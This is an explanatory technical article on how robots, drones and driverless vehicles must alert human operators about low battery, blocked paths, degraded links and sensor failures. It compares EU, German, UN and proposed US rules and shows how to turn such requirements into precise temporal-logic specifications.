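# Mandatory operator notification in autonomous systems: low battery, blocked path, degraded link and sensor failure

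## What a notification requirement asks for, and the five steps it depends on

An operator notification requirement is a rule that a robot, drone or driverless vehicle must alert a human whenever one of several listed problems occurs, typically a low battery, a blocked path, a degraded communication link or a sensor failure. Some of these rules come from laws and standards, and others from the specification that a customer and a manufacturer agree on for one machine. The rule is usually a short statement such as "the system shall alert the operator when ...", sometimes with the word "always" added.

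An autonomous system is a machine that carries out a task without continuous human control. "Robot" is short for any such machine where the type does not matter. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines autonomy as the capacity to perceive the surroundings and pursue objectives without direct outside guidance, particularly from human operators. The operator is the person responsible for responding to the system's notifications, who may be beside the machine or at a screen far away. Legal terms for this person include remote pilot, supervisor and technical supervisor.

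How closely operators watch their robots varies. Clearpath Robotics, which makes unmanned ground vehicles, tells its customers that a trained operator must monitor the vehicle at all times while it navigates by itself. An operator who did that would need few alerts. Many industrial customers, however, want robots that don't need constant watching. Boston Dynamics' sales page *3 ways mobile robots improve industrial inspections* recommends inspection robots partly because control-room staff can do other work and receive an alert when the robot finds a problem. Those alerts concern the plant, such as a gas leak, but staff who are free to look away also need alerts about the robot itself. Peerless's *ExR-2 Robot Operating Guide* (2023) advises supervisors of a tracked plant-inspection robot to start with two simultaneous missions and take on more as they gain experience. When one person supervises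 several robots, alerts have to replace some of the watching.

A contingency is an abnormal condition, specified in advance, that calls for a response. A notification rule covers only these specified conditions, and Gammelli and colleagues warn that nobody can list in advance every situation a robot will meet.

### Telling a human and acting

A notification is a message or signal meant to make the operator aware of a contingency. A fallback is what the system does by itself when no human response arrives, such as stopping, returning or landing. A robot may do both within the same second, but either can happen without the other. *Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions* (2025) includes a fallback for Astrobee, NASA's free-flying robot on the International Space Station. When Astrobee loses the signal from the ground, it holds its position, keeps recording video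 to its own storage, and reconnects once the signal returns. It can do this even when nobody on the ground can receive its messages.

Good designs also separate the two functions in software. *From Companion to Guardian* (2026) describes a four-legged robot that alerts people when an older person may need emergency help. It can send alerts through a pop-up, a dashboard on the home network, email and text message. These alerts run independently of the robot's own response, so a text message that fails or arrives late does not delay what the robot does in the room.

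An alert also differs from ordinary status information. Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, sorted 361 requirements from 14 standards, reports and papers, and separated information that keeps a human aware from information that compels or directs a response. The five experts they interviewed found the distinction useful but pointed out that information can move from one category to the other. Battery charge is an example. The collection includes a NASA requirement to display battery power against the distance the robot has to travel. For most of a shift those figures are background, but once the charge will barely cover the trip home, the operator has a decision to make. The purpose of a notification is to mark that change.

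### Why designers involve a human at all

Designers bring in a human even when a robot can stop itself or drive home, because the human may have information, authority or physical means that the robot lacks. Mavridou and colleagues examined who does what after a failure and found that the robot detects it, the human typically chooses the response, and both carry it out.

The missing information is often a judgement about what the sensors have picked up. *Hector UI* (2025) describes an operator interface for rescue and inspection robots, with a mode in which the robot runs the mission alone but may ask the operator to confirm that it has found a victim. Sometimes the robot lacks even the raw observation. *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that in outdoor trials, a parked truck stood on the course and the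 way round it led into the oncoming lane. The robot could not detect and safely avoid fast-moving cars, so the operator walking with it pressed the emergency stop. A remote operator would have needed an alert about the cars, which this robot had no means of detecting.

Physical means can be simple. In the same trials, a misplaced road cone blocked the path in a zone where the team had switched off obstacle avoidance to keep the robot from swerving onto the road. The operator picked up the cone and the run continued. *Utilization of Robots for Autonomous Inspection in Offshore Unmanned Facilities* (Hara, Sakurai and Tanigawa, 2025) describes a test route where people covered an obstacle on a stair landing with a wooden base so that the robot could drive over it.

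A robot also needs authority to act, since it may have a clear path but no permission to take it. Hara and colleagues mention areas of offshore platforms that nobody may enter without a permit. Mavridou and colleagues' collection includes an ISO requirement that, after a detected failure, autonomous operation may resume only when someone deliberately restarts it from outside the shared workspace.

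But a system can call a human without handing over control. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a hypothetical robot that measures radiation at a nuclear site. In its emergency mode, the robot halts, waits for people to fetch it, and ignores the operator's commands in case one is unsafe.

### An inspection robot and its four rules

The example here is an invented wheeled inspection robot that patrols an industrial plant while an operator watches from a remote control room. Its 500 Wh battery lasts five hours at an average draw of 100 W. It navigates with a laser scanner (LiDAR), which measures distances with a sweeping beam. A radio link connects it to the control room. "Link" here means the whole communication path between the robot and the operator's station, including any access points and servers. Similar robots are on the market.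 Uncrewed Systems' *Robotnik RB-WATCHER* describes a four-wheeled inspection robot that weighs 73 kg, drives at 2.5 m/s and runs for five hours.

The specification of the invented robot contains four rules:

- The robot shall always alert the operator when the battery is low.
- The robot shall always alert the operator when its path is blocked.
- The robot shall always alert the operator when the link is degraded.
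- The robot shall always alert the operator when a sensor has failed.

These rules are easy to read but leave a lot unspecified. They do not define what battery level counts as low, or how long an obstacle must remain before the path counts as blocked. They also set no deadline, meaning the longest time allowed between the start of a contingency and a stated later step, such as the arrival of the alert. Engineers can use formal notation to specify these details.

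Nothing specifies what should happen after the alert either, and this omission seems common. Mavridou and colleagues tested their categories on a second collection of 448 requirements from 19 other sources. Forty dealt with showing the human the system's status, and one dealt with recovery from failure. They call this scarcity a genuine gap in specifications, though they chose the sources to cover varied fields and did not aim for a complete survey.

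### One low-battery alert, from the battery to the operator

A notification has to pass through the five steps of the notification chain: detect, send, deliver, present and notice. Suppose the designers set the low-battery threshold at 100 Wh, a fifth of a full charge, and the robot's battery falls below it at the far end of the plant.

Software on the robot detects the contingency by comparing the measured charge with the threshold. This can go wrong even when no part is broken. *Agentic AI for Robot Control* (2026) describes an experiment in which a robot set out for three points while its simulated battery ran down. In repeated trials, the robot broke off the mission, returned to its shelter and recharged. But the software checked for events only between actions. If the charge fell below the threshold just after a long drive had begun, the robot could keep moving away from the shelter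 until that drive ended. At 2.5 m/s, two minutes of driving away would add 300 m to the return trip.

Next, a program on the robot has to compose the alert and pass it to the radio. That program may have crashed, or it may be waiting for a busy processor. Mitchell, Blanche and colleagues (2021), in *Symbiotic System of Systems Design for Safe and Resilient Autonomous Robotics*, treated a busy processor as a fault worth its own warning. They ran a wheeled Husky robot through an inspection at a training site that resembled an offshore substation, and one of the three faults they induced was a shortage of processor time and memory. Such a shortage can delay software that the mission depends on, and it could also delay an alert program on the same computer.

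Delivery takes the message across the link. With the ExR-2 robot, messages travel over a mobile or Wi-Fi network to a server, usually run by a cloud company, and from there to the control station. Peerless reminds customers to check that no firewall blocks the connection between the server and the station, so an alert can fail to arrive even when the robot's radio signal is perfect. Conditions inside the training site made wireless communication hard for Mitchell and colleagues, who added a base station and high-gain transceivers. A link may also be too limited for what the robot has to report. *Lessons from the Field* (2026) recounts a real industrial emergency for which the team had a box of extra sensors and software that needed Wi-Fi to reach the operator's station. During the mission only the manufacturer's own radio was in use, so the operator had three camera views and a picture of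 the robot's joints, but nothing from the extra sensors.

The control station must then present the alert as something a person can see or hear. This step fails if the signal is in the wrong place. According to MiR's *Light indicators and speaker* page, light bands on its mobile robots show a blocked path or an error, and their ends flash red when the battery is down to its last one percent. A worker in the aisle can see these lights, but an operator in a remote control room cannot. A signal can also be ambiguous. *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (2026) describes two signalling schemes. The simpler one used red lights pulsing once a second for an internal error and much the same red pulse for a blocked path. In the richer one, a small humanoid robot looked and pointed at the obstacle while announcing that the way was blocked.

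Last, the operator has to notice the notification. They may be busy with another robot or out of the room. Monotony during long, quiet shifts also reduces alertness, and Mavridou and colleagues want requirements to cover this problem as well as overload.

The Husky trial shows most of this chain working. When the low-battery fault occurred, the robot stopped by itself and waited for recovery, and the operator's display showed the fault in red. A milder warning about a warming motor informed the operator without stopping the mission. The evidence is modest because Mitchell and colleagues triggered the faults in software during a demonstration at one site, and it covers the chain only as far as the display.

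All five steps have to succeed for the operator to learn of the problem. If each step worked 99 times in 100, independently of the others, all five would work 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951 of the time, and about one alert in twenty would be lost. Real steps are not independent, because a flat battery disables the sensors, the computer and the radio together.

An acknowledgement is a reply showing that a notification was received, and the type of reply can indicate how far the alert got. An automatic reply from the control station is evidence that the alert was delivered, while a reply the operator sends by pressing a button is evidence that somebody noticed it.

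### The difficulty with "always"

A blocked path leaves the reporting chain intact, as does a low battery while some charge remains. The rules on degraded links and sensor failures are harder to satisfy because these faults damage the means of reporting them.

A degraded link still carries some messages, but too few or too late for the task. The notice that the link is degraded has to cross that same link, so the operator is less likely to receive it as the link gets worse. Moving robots routinely face this problem. In *Reliability Engineering for Hybrid Robot-Cloud Systems*, a talk about humanoid robots in warehouses and factories, Bogle and Corpuz (2026) describe a robot as a computer on unreliable Wi-Fi and add that movement makes the network even less stable.

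A sensor-failure notice may depend on the sensor that failed. Peerless lists conditions that defeat a laser scanner: rain, steam and snow obstruct the beam, and the scanner does not detect clear materials such as glass doors. Suppose the scanner on the inspection robot fails so that its readings look like an empty corridor, and nothing else on board contradicts them. The sensor-failure alert never starts, and the blocked-path alert has lost its source of data too. This is a silent failure, which produces no signal, so the operator sees the same quiet screen a healthy robot would produce and assumes normal operation. Bogle and Corpuz recommend "explicit unknown states", which on an operator's display could mean showing the robot's condition as unknown instead of leaving the last good reading in place.

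The ExR-2 has a fallback for part of this problem. By default, the robot stops during an autonomous mission if its connection to the supervisor's control station is broken for more than five seconds. It then has a lost link, meaning one that has been inadequate for longer than a set time, which triggers the fallback. The robot can time the outage and brake on its own, but it needs the connection to put a message on the supervisor's screen. Peerless writes that a pop-up will "usually" appear to explain why a mission was interrupted, and he lists a lost wireless connection first among the causes.

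The inspection robot's four rules use "always" where Peerless uses "usually". The robot carries out only the first two of the five steps, detecting and sending. Delivery depends on the network, presentation on the control station, and noticing on a person, and each of these can fail while the robot works as designed. Anyone who writes "always alert the operator" into a specification is therefore promising something the robot does not fully control.

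## What laws and standards require

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/945* (2019) sets out which warnings a drone sold in the European Union must give its remote pilot, the person responsible for a safe flight. When a drone flies itself, the remote pilot monitors its course and must remain able to intervene. The regulation sorts drones into seven classes, C0 to C6. Class C1 covers drones that weigh less than 900 g or would hit a person's head with less than 80 joules of energy. The weight limit is 4 kg for C2 and 25 kg for C3.

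None of the regulation's warning duties contains the word "always". Readers can compare these duties with other rules by asking which contingency triggers the alert, who receives it, how soon, by what means, and what happens if it does not arrive.

### European rules for drones

Drones in classes C1, C2 and C3 must give the pilot a clear warning when the battery is low, early enough to leave "sufficient time to safely land". The regulation sets no percentage. Each manufacturer must work out the right level for each model, since a heavy drone at 120 m needs more energy to come down than a small one at head height. A safe landing can also take less charge than a flight home, so a drone three kilometres away appears to comply if it warns its pilot when it has enough charge to reach the nearest field but not to return.

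The duty also covers the battery in the pilot's control unit. If that battery runs out, the pilot may lose the screen that shows all the other warnings.

The closest requirement to a sensor-failure alert concerns positioning. Drones in these three classes have a geo-awareness function, which compares the drone's position with official data on restricted airspace and warns the pilot of a possible breach. The drone must also warn the pilot when its positioning or navigation systems can no longer support that function. This covers both broken parts and lost signals, such as when tall buildings block a working satellite receiver. But it leaves out many sensors, so the regulation requires no warning if an obstacle camera fails and the drone can still determine its position.

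For a lost link, the rules for classes C1 to C3 require the drone to act but do not require an alert. The drone must have a reliable and predictable way to recover the link. If that fails, it must end the flight in a way that reduces the effect on others in the air or on the ground. The manufacturer's instructions must describe what the drone does when the link fails, so the pilot can learn this beforehand.

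The rules for class C5 drones and for class C6 drones, which can fly a programmed route at up to 50 m/s, add link alerts to the C3 requirements. Drones in both classes must let the pilot monitor link quality continuously. They must also alert the pilot when the link is likely to fail or become too degraded for safe flight, and again when it is lost. Only tethered C5 drones are exempt.

The drone can report a weakening signal over the link while the link still works. Once the link is lost, the control unit has to detect that the drone's signal has stopped and raise the alert itself. The European Commission does not spell this out, but with a single link there is no other way to do it.

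Even these classes have gaps. They inherit the low-battery warning from C3, but it covers only batteries, and a C6 drone may run on fuel. The positioning warning applies only if the drone has a geo-awareness function, which is optional in both classes.

The regulation also provides for an alert to people other than the pilot. Drones in classes C1 to C3, except tethered C3 drones, must broadcast identification data that ordinary mobile devices nearby can receive. The data includes an indication of the drone's emergency status. Because the broadcast comes straight from the aircraft, a police officer in range could in principle learn of an emergency while the pilot's link is down. The regulation's list of definitions does not cover what counts as an emergency.

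The regulation does not cover drones that fly only indoors. For some riskier outdoor flights, the national authority sets the drone's technical features in an individual authorisation, so the alerts can vary between operators.

### European rules for machines on the ground

An inspection robot in a factory falls under another law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it repeals the older Machinery Directive, according to a 2026 document from the Northern Ireland Assembly. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, an article on a 2026 amendment that changed how the regulation fits with the EU's AI Act, gives the same date.

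The regulation requires autonomous mobile machines to have a supervisory function "where relevant". This function lets a remote supervisor receive information from the machine and stop it, start it or move it to a safe position. It must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning, and alert them to present or impending situations that are unforeseen or dangerous and require them to intervene.

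This duty is much broader than the drone warnings and harder to apply, because it names none of the four contingencies. Suppose the hypothetical inspection robot is at the far end of the plant with 100 Wh left. If it can drive back and recharge by itself, nobody has to intervene and the duty does not seem to apply. If it cannot, somebody has to fetch it. But a manufacturer could argue that this situation is neither unforeseen nor dangerous, because a low battery is foreseeable and a robot that stops in an empty corridor may endanger nobody. A pallet left across the corridor is more plausibly unforeseen.

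The section on supervision ends by requiring that the machine be unable to operate when the supervisory function is not active. It does not define "active", which matters most when the radio link fails. If a broken link makes the function inactive, the robot has to stop, as the ExR-2 does by default after five seconds. If the function counts as active whenever it is switched on, the robot could continue its patrol while the supervisor looks at a frozen screen. The first reading fits better with the duty to give a complete and accurate view. Even under that reading, the section sets no time limit, so the manufacturer has to decide how long an outage may last.

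The regulation also requires that an interruption of the power supply or the communication network not lead to a hazardous situation. An autonomous mobile machine must perform its safety functions by itself, even when a supervisor gives it orders, so an alert to the supervisor cannot replace the machine's own protective stop.

The rules for remote-controlled machines are more explicit about the link. Such a machine must stop automatically if it detects no validation signal within a specified time. The signal works like a heartbeat, a message that one side sends at regular intervals so that its absence reveals a failure. Again, the regulation does not set the number of seconds.

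EU law also requires that, where a warning device on a mobile machine is essential for safety, the operator must have a means of checking that it works, and any failure of the device must be apparent to the operator. This addresses silent failures, such as a burnt-out bulb in a warning lamp. The drone classes have no comparable rule.

### The unfinished US rule for long-range drones

US law on long-distance drone flights is changing. *Beyond Line of Sight*, a 2026 analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that most commercial drones cannot fly out of the pilot's sight without an individual waiver. Under these rules, known as Part 107, a pilot or a network of observers keeps the drone in view throughout the flight. They can see if it stops or drifts off course, but not how much battery it has left.

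The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published Part 108, its proposed rule for routine flights beyond visual line of sight, on 7 August 2025. The proposal would replace the traditional remote pilot with an operations supervisor, who is responsible for a company's flights, and flight coordinators, who oversee the aircraft. Anyone who must receive an alert under such a system will often have no other way to learn of the problem.

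The FAA's Part 108 rule was not yet final at the start of December 2026. The trade association Vertical Aviation International reported that the FAA had sent the final text for White House review on 10 July, but that its contents were not yet public (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). The review was still under way on 3 December, four days before the statutory deadline (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). Until the FAA publishes the final rule, manufacturers can use the 2025 proposal as a guide to the agency's thinking but cannot rely on its wording.

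### Driverless road vehicles

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in approved operating areas. The amendment created the role of technical supervisor, a person who can deactivate the vehicle or approve a manoeuvre remotely but does not have to watch it constantly. The vehicle must report any impairment of its functions to this person immediately. When it needs the supervisor to deactivate it or approve a manoeuvre, it must give a visible, audible or otherwise perceptible signal early enough for the supervisor to respond.

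The same law also applies when a vehicle can get past an obstruction only by breaking a traffic rule, such as by crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry. The vehicle must first enter a minimal-risk condition, which means stopping in the safest place possible with its hazard lights on. It then proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge it. The supervisor must by law assess the proposal. If the radio connection breaks, the vehicle must enter the minimal-risk condition on its own.

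UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020 for automated lane keeping, covers operators who are already in the driving seat. When the car needs the driver to take over, it issues a transition demand, which must become more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still does not take over, the car begins a manoeuvre to stop itself. This manoeuvre normally begins no earlier than ten seconds after the demand started, but it may begin immediately if there is a severe failure.

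The car can detect the driver taking control, which counts as acknowledging the demand. The demand also does not cross a radio link, so time limits in seconds are easier to set than for a remote supervisor, who may be looking at another vehicle.

### What technical standards add

Technical standards often cover the human side in more detail, although many bind a manufacturer only when a law, a regulator or a contract makes them mandatory. The 361 requirements that Mavridou and colleagues first collected illustrate this detail. Thirty-five concern the visibility of the system's status and ten concern notification of a mode change, together about one requirement in eight.

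A fallback is usually a mode change. When the inspection robot stops its patrol and heads for the charger, for example, the operator needs to know that the change is intended. A NASA requirement in the collection makes such notices mandatory for mode changes in safety-critical operations. Requirements for such notices are rarer in the second collection, where Mavridou and colleagues counted six, none from aerospace and aviation, emergency response or healthcare.

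The NASA requirement on battery power and travel distance is a good model for a status display. It requires the system's present state, a projection of its future state and the uncertainty of that projection. For the inspection robot, a display could show that 100 Wh remain and that the drive back will use 30 to 50 Wh. The European drone rule requires a warning at one moment, whereas an operator with this display could watch the margin shrink and recall the robot before any alarm sounded.

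The collection is also more specific than the European laws about when and how to warn the operator. An FAA standard recommends that early warnings of an automation failure allow for the time the user needs to adjust to the extra work. An operator handling two other robots would need more notice than one watching a single machine. The US Code of Federal Regulations requires warning and caution alerts to attract attention through at least two senses, such as sight and hearing, while the European drone regulation asks only for a "clear" warning.

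NASA's requirements also cover situations that exceed a system's limits. One requires the system to take protective action, or ask the operator to take control, when it exceeds its safety threshold. Read literally, the "or" permits a system that only asks, even if nobody is there to answer. Another requires decision aids, which are tools that recommend a course of action, to notify the operator when a problem is beyond their capability. Such requirements are scarce. Mavridou and colleagues found three in their first collection and none in the second.

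These counts group requirements by purpose, not by the event that triggers them, so they don't show how many requirements concern batteries or blocked paths. Mavridou and colleagues acknowledge that they used English-language sources and Western standards, with aerospace heavily represented.

### The duties side by side

The table compares the main duties on the five points. It gives the German rules as adopted in 2021 and the UN rules as adopted in 2020. It omits Part 108 because that rule has no final text.

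| Rule | Contingency | Who receives the alert | How soon | By what means | If the message does not arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, drones C1 to C3 | Low battery in the drone or control unit | Remote pilot | Early enough to land safely | "Clear warning" | Not specified |
| Same | Positioning too poor for geo-awareness | Remote pilot | Not specified | Warning alert | Not specified |
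| Same | Lost link | Nobody; the instructions describe the drone's behaviour | Before the flight | Written instructions | Drone recovers the link or ends the flight |
| Same regulation, drones C5 and C6 | Link likely to fail or degrade, then link lost | Remote pilot | Before the loss, and again when it happens | Two separate alerts | Drone recovers the link or ends the flight |
| European Parliament and Council, autonomous mobile machines | Unforeseen or dangerous situation that needs intervention | Supervisor | While present or impending | Information the supervisor receives remotely | No operation without an active supervisory function |
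| German Road Traffic Act | Impaired function, or a manoeuvre that needs approval | Technical supervisor | Immediately for impairment; with time in reserve for a manoeuvre | Visible, audible or otherwise perceptible signal | Vehicle stops safely if the radio link breaks |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Driver needs to take over | Driver in the seat | More insistent within 4 seconds | Visual signal with sound or vibration | Car starts to stop itself, normally after at least 10 seconds |

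Only the UN regulation gives times in seconds. The others describe the purpose of the timing, such as a safe landing, or leave the timing to the manufacturer. This flexibility is useful because a single number would not suit both a 500 g drone and a 20-tonne mining truck, but two manufacturers can choose very different thresholds and both claim to comply.

Each rule also requires an alert to only one role, and none names a second person for the robot to contact if the first is away from the screen. The two EU alert duties don't require an acknowledgement either. Without one, a drone cannot distinguish a pilot who misses a low-battery warning from one who sees it but decides to keep flying.

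### Which contingencies the rules cover

The rules cover lost links most fully. The laws for drones, machines and German driverless vehicles all address what the machine does when communication fails, and none relies on a message getting through. Degraded links get less coverage. Drones in classes C5 and C6 must give an alert before a link becomes unsafe, but the regulation does not specify how many lost messages or how much delay makes it unsafe. International aviation bodies have defined link states more precisely.

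Requirements for low-battery warnings depend on the type of machine. European law requires a specific warning on drones, because they fall when the battery runs out. The rule covers every class from C1 up except C4, which is for manually flown aircraft with almost no automatic functions. The Machinery Regulation's section on batteries in mobile machines covers hazards such as leaking electrolyte and collisions on the way to the charging station, but it does not require a low-battery warning.

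Rules on sensor failure tend to describe the function that has stopped working, so legislators don't have to list every camera and scanner. The German law's term, "impairment", is the broadest, and the drone rule on positioning is much narrower. Neither rule deals with silent failures, because an alert still depends on the machine detecting the impairment.

Of the four conditions, the rules cover blocked paths least. The drone regulation comes closest to covering them. If a drone has a function that keeps it out of certain airspace, the pilot must receive clear information when that function stops the drone from entering. This rule does not cover physical obstacles such as trees or cranes. To prevent collisions, the Machinery Regulation requires an autonomous mobile machine to work inside a protected enclosure, to detect people, animals and other obstacles that could create a risk, or both.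 A robot that detects a pallet and waits behind it all night has met the obstacle requirement, and its supervisor must be told only if the wait counts as an unforeseen or dangerous situation that needs intervention.

The likely reason is that these laws exist mainly to protect people, and a stationary ground robot seldom hurts anyone. But a robot stuck behind a pallet is not checking for gas leaks, which is a problem for the plant owner. European law does little to address this, so the contract for the inspection robot has to state how long a path may stay blocked before the operator receives an alert.

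## Turning "always alert the operator" into a precise requirement

The first of the inspection robot's four rules says that the robot shall always alert the operator when the battery is low. Two engineers could read the same log of a patrol and disagree about whether the robot complied. Standards have this weakness on a larger scale. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, wrote that it was not yet possible to turn written standards into formal specifications that software tools can check. One rule for one robot is an easier case, but somebody still has to answer six questions:

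- What triggers the alert? For this robot, a remaining charge below 100 Wh.
- What is the deadline? Ten seconds.
- Who receives the alert? The operator on duty in the control room.
- What does it contain? The remaining charge, the robot's next action and the reason for it.
- Does the robot repeat it? Yes, every minute until the operator responds.
- When does the alert clear? When the charge has risen above 120 Wh.

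The numbers are assumptions for the example, since a real threshold depends on the battery and the distance to the charger. The alert's content follows *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* by Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer (2020), who design drones for emergency services. When a drone explains a decision, they want it to give the information it had, the decision itself and a reason that a person can understand.

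It is easy to leave the deadline out of a requirement. *Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions* collected 116 requirements whose original wording often omitted the timing, so the paper mostly inferred it from the mission. It classed at least 25 of the 116 as delayed reactions, which have to happen "eventually".

### The rule in temporal logic

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about what is true at different moments. In this notation the low-battery rule becomes:

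G(low → F[0,10 s] sent)

Each part has a reading in plain English:

- "low" means that the robot's low-battery flag is on.
- "sent" means that the robot is passing a low-battery notice to its radio.
- The arrow → reads "if ... then". An if-then statement is false only when the first part is true and the second is false.
- F reads "at some moment from now on", and [0,10 s] limits this to the next ten seconds.
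- G reads "at every moment".

In English, the whole formula reads, "At every moment, if the low-battery flag is on, the robot sends a low-battery notice at some moment in the next ten seconds."

Without the time limit in brackets, you could never prove from a log that the robot broke the rule, because it might still send the notice later. Linear temporal logic, the version most common in robotics, has G and F but can't express time limits in seconds. An extension called metric temporal logic adds them.

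The formula also requires the robot to keep sending notices while the flag stays on, because G applies the test at every moment. Suppose the flag comes on at 0 s and the robot sends one notice at 3 s. At 4 s the flag is still on, so the formula requires another notice by 14 s. At an average draw of 100 W, the final 100 Wh lasts an hour, and the robot would have to send about 360 notices in that time.

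An engineer who wants one notice has to trigger it at the moment the flag comes on. FRET, a NASA tool for writing requirements, uses "whenever" for a condition that continues to hold and "upon" for one that has just become true. Even specialists can pick the wrong one. The space catalogue's pattern for mission phases first used "whenever", and was changed to "upon" after discussion with outside experts. From here on, "low" means the moment the flag comes on, and the formula stays the same.

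### Sent, delivered, shown or acknowledged

The last word of the formula determines how much of the notification chain the rule covers. The table shows an example of a notice travelling to the operator, with times in seconds after the flag comes on.

| Last word of the formula | What has to happen | Time | Within 10 s? | Where the record is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent | Robot passes the notice to its radio | 1 s | Yes | Robot |
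| Delivered | Control station receives it | 4 s | Yes | Control station |
| Shown | Control station displays it | 5 s | Yes | Control station |
| Acknowledged by the station | Automatic reply reaches the robot | 7 s | Yes | Robot |
| Acknowledged by the operator | Reply from the operator's button press reaches the robot | 42 s | No | Robot |

The same patrol passes four versions of the rule and fails the fifth. The versions also differ in what an engineer needs in order to check them. For the "delivered" and "shown" versions, the engineer has to compare times from two clocks. If the station's clock is seven seconds ahead of the robot's, a notice that arrived at 4 s appears to have arrived at 11 s, which is too late.

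Even the fifth version can be wrong about the operator, who may notice an alert and deal with it without pressing anything. The later words are more useful to the plant owner and depend less on the robot. Whether a robot can meet a rule about delivery depends on what its link can guarantee.

### Three bad patrols that satisfy the formula

A timed trace is a list of events and the times at which they happened. Engineers can test a formula by inventing traces, including some that describe a plainly unacceptable patrol, and checking which ones violate it.

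| Trace | Flag comes on | Robot sends a notice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late notice | 0 s | 12 s | Violated |
| Stuck gauge | Never, although the battery runs flat | Never | Satisfied |
| Shared notice | 0 s and again at 6 s | 8 s | Satisfied |
| Flickering reading | Every 2 s for a minute, 30 times in all | 30 times | Satisfied |

The formula correctly rejects the late notice, but it accepts the other three.

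In the second trace, the battery gauge has stuck at 300 Wh. The flag never comes on, so the "if" part is never true and the rule asks for nothing. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. The formula is about the flag, while the plant owner cares about the charge, so the specification needs a second rule to connect them:

G(falls → F[0,3 s] low)

Here "falls" refers to the moment when the true charge drops below 100 Wh. A test engineer with a separate meter can check this rule, but the robot can't do so by itself, because its only information about the charge comes from the gauge.

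The notice in the third trace comes within ten seconds of both triggers, so it satisfies the rule twice. For a battery this does little harm, since both triggers have the same cause. It matters more if the engineer uses the same formula for blocked paths. The robot meets a pallet, turns into a side corridor and meets a parked trolley six seconds later. It sends one notice that its path is blocked, and the operator has the pallet removed while the trolley stays where it is. To prevent this, the rule can number the events and require a matching notice for each:

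G(low(n) → F[0,10 s] sent(n)), for every event number n

The flickering reading can produce too many notices. A battery's voltage dips when the motors start, and a simple gauge may register the dip as a loss of charge, so the flag can go on and off repeatedly near 100 Wh. The formula sets a latest time for each notice but no maximum number of notices, so thirty in a minute would satisfy it. Numbering the events makes this worse, because the numbered formula requires a notice for each of the thirty triggers, whereas five well-timed notices would have covered them all under the original.

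A clearing condition solves this. Once the alert has started, it stays active until the charge is clearly higher, and no new event can begin before then. With these repairs, the low-battery rule reads:

> When the measured charge has been below 100 Wh for three seconds and no low-battery alert is active, the robot shall start a new numbered alert. Within ten seconds of starting it, the robot shall send the control-room operator a notice with the alert's number, the remaining charge, the robot's next action and the reason. The robot shall repeat the notice every 60 seconds until the operator acknowledges it or the alert clears. The alert clears when the measured charge has been above 120 Wh for three seconds.

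The three-second wait filters out brief dips but adds to the delay. The robot may send the first notice 13 seconds after the charge falls below the threshold, so anyone who quotes a ten-second deadline has to say when the ten seconds start.

### What the robot does and what the operator knows

Even the longer rule describes only what the robot does. The plant owner wants the operator to know about the battery. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, two software researchers, explained the difference in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997). In their terms, a requirement is a statement about the world that people want to be true, and a specification describes what the machine must do at its boundary with the world. Statements about how the world behaves, known as domain assumptions, have to connect the two. Engineers can write the relationship like this:

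S, K ⊢ R

This reads: "From the specification S and the domain assumptions K together, the requirement R follows."

Suppose the requirement is that the operator knows about the low battery within 60 seconds of the charge falling below 100 Wh. The specification accounts for the first 13 seconds. The argument then needs at least four assumptions: the gauge is accurate, the link delivers the notice within 5 seconds, the control station displays it within 2 seconds, and an operator reads it within another 40 seconds, which brings the total to 60.

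If the operator leaves the room for ten minutes, the last assumption is false. The robot still meets its specification, so testing it alone would find no fault, but the operator doesn't know about the battery. Writing the assumptions down lets the plant assign responsibility for each one, for example the 5 seconds to the network team and the 40 to the shift manager.

Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) state one such assumption in *DesCert*. They developed a safety module for a small drone whose messages to the ground station use the MAVLink protocol. They note that MAVLink does not guarantee delivery, so the software may have to check repeatedly whether a message has had its effect. A specification that only requires the software to send a message omits this check.

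### Requirements in controlled English

Few operators or plant owners can read temporal logic. Structured requirement languages instead use sentences that look like English but follow a strict grammar, so that software can analyse them.

Shankar and colleagues wrote their module's requirements in one of these languages, CLEAR. The module handles six contingencies: low battery, loss of satellite positioning (GPS), loss of the ground station's signal, and three ways of flying outside the permitted area. CLEAR has a built-in phrase for duration, "has been ... for ... seconds". One rule is, in essence, that when GPS has been lost for 3 seconds, the drone shall hover.

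A program called Text2Test then searches the rules for contradictions and gaps. In the team's microwave oven example, one rule keeps the heating on while the oven is cooking and another keeps it off while the door is open, so the rules conflict when somebody opens the door during cooking. For the inspection robot, "drive to the charger while the battery is low" and "stand still while the path is blocked" conflict in the same way.

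Text2Test found no contradictions in the drone's rules. But it analysed the rules for each contingency separately, so it could have missed conflicts between, for example, the battery rules and the link rules. The team left those checks for a later phase. They also used a model checker, a program that searches a model of the system for any state that breaks a given property. It confirmed that the drone is never in its normal flight state when the battery is below a threshold. That property doesn't cover whether the ground station is informed of the problem.

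A strict grammar can still leave timing unclear. In the team's informal description, GPS loss begins after 3 seconds without a signal, and the drone then hovers for 5 seconds before ending the flight. The formal rule ends the flight when the drone is hovering and GPS "has been" lost for 5 seconds. If those 5 seconds start when the signal disappears, the drone hovers for only 2 seconds.

FRET's language has seven fields, including condition and timing. Only the component name, the word "shall" and the response are mandatory. The timing field prompts the author to consider a deadline, but the author can leave it blank.

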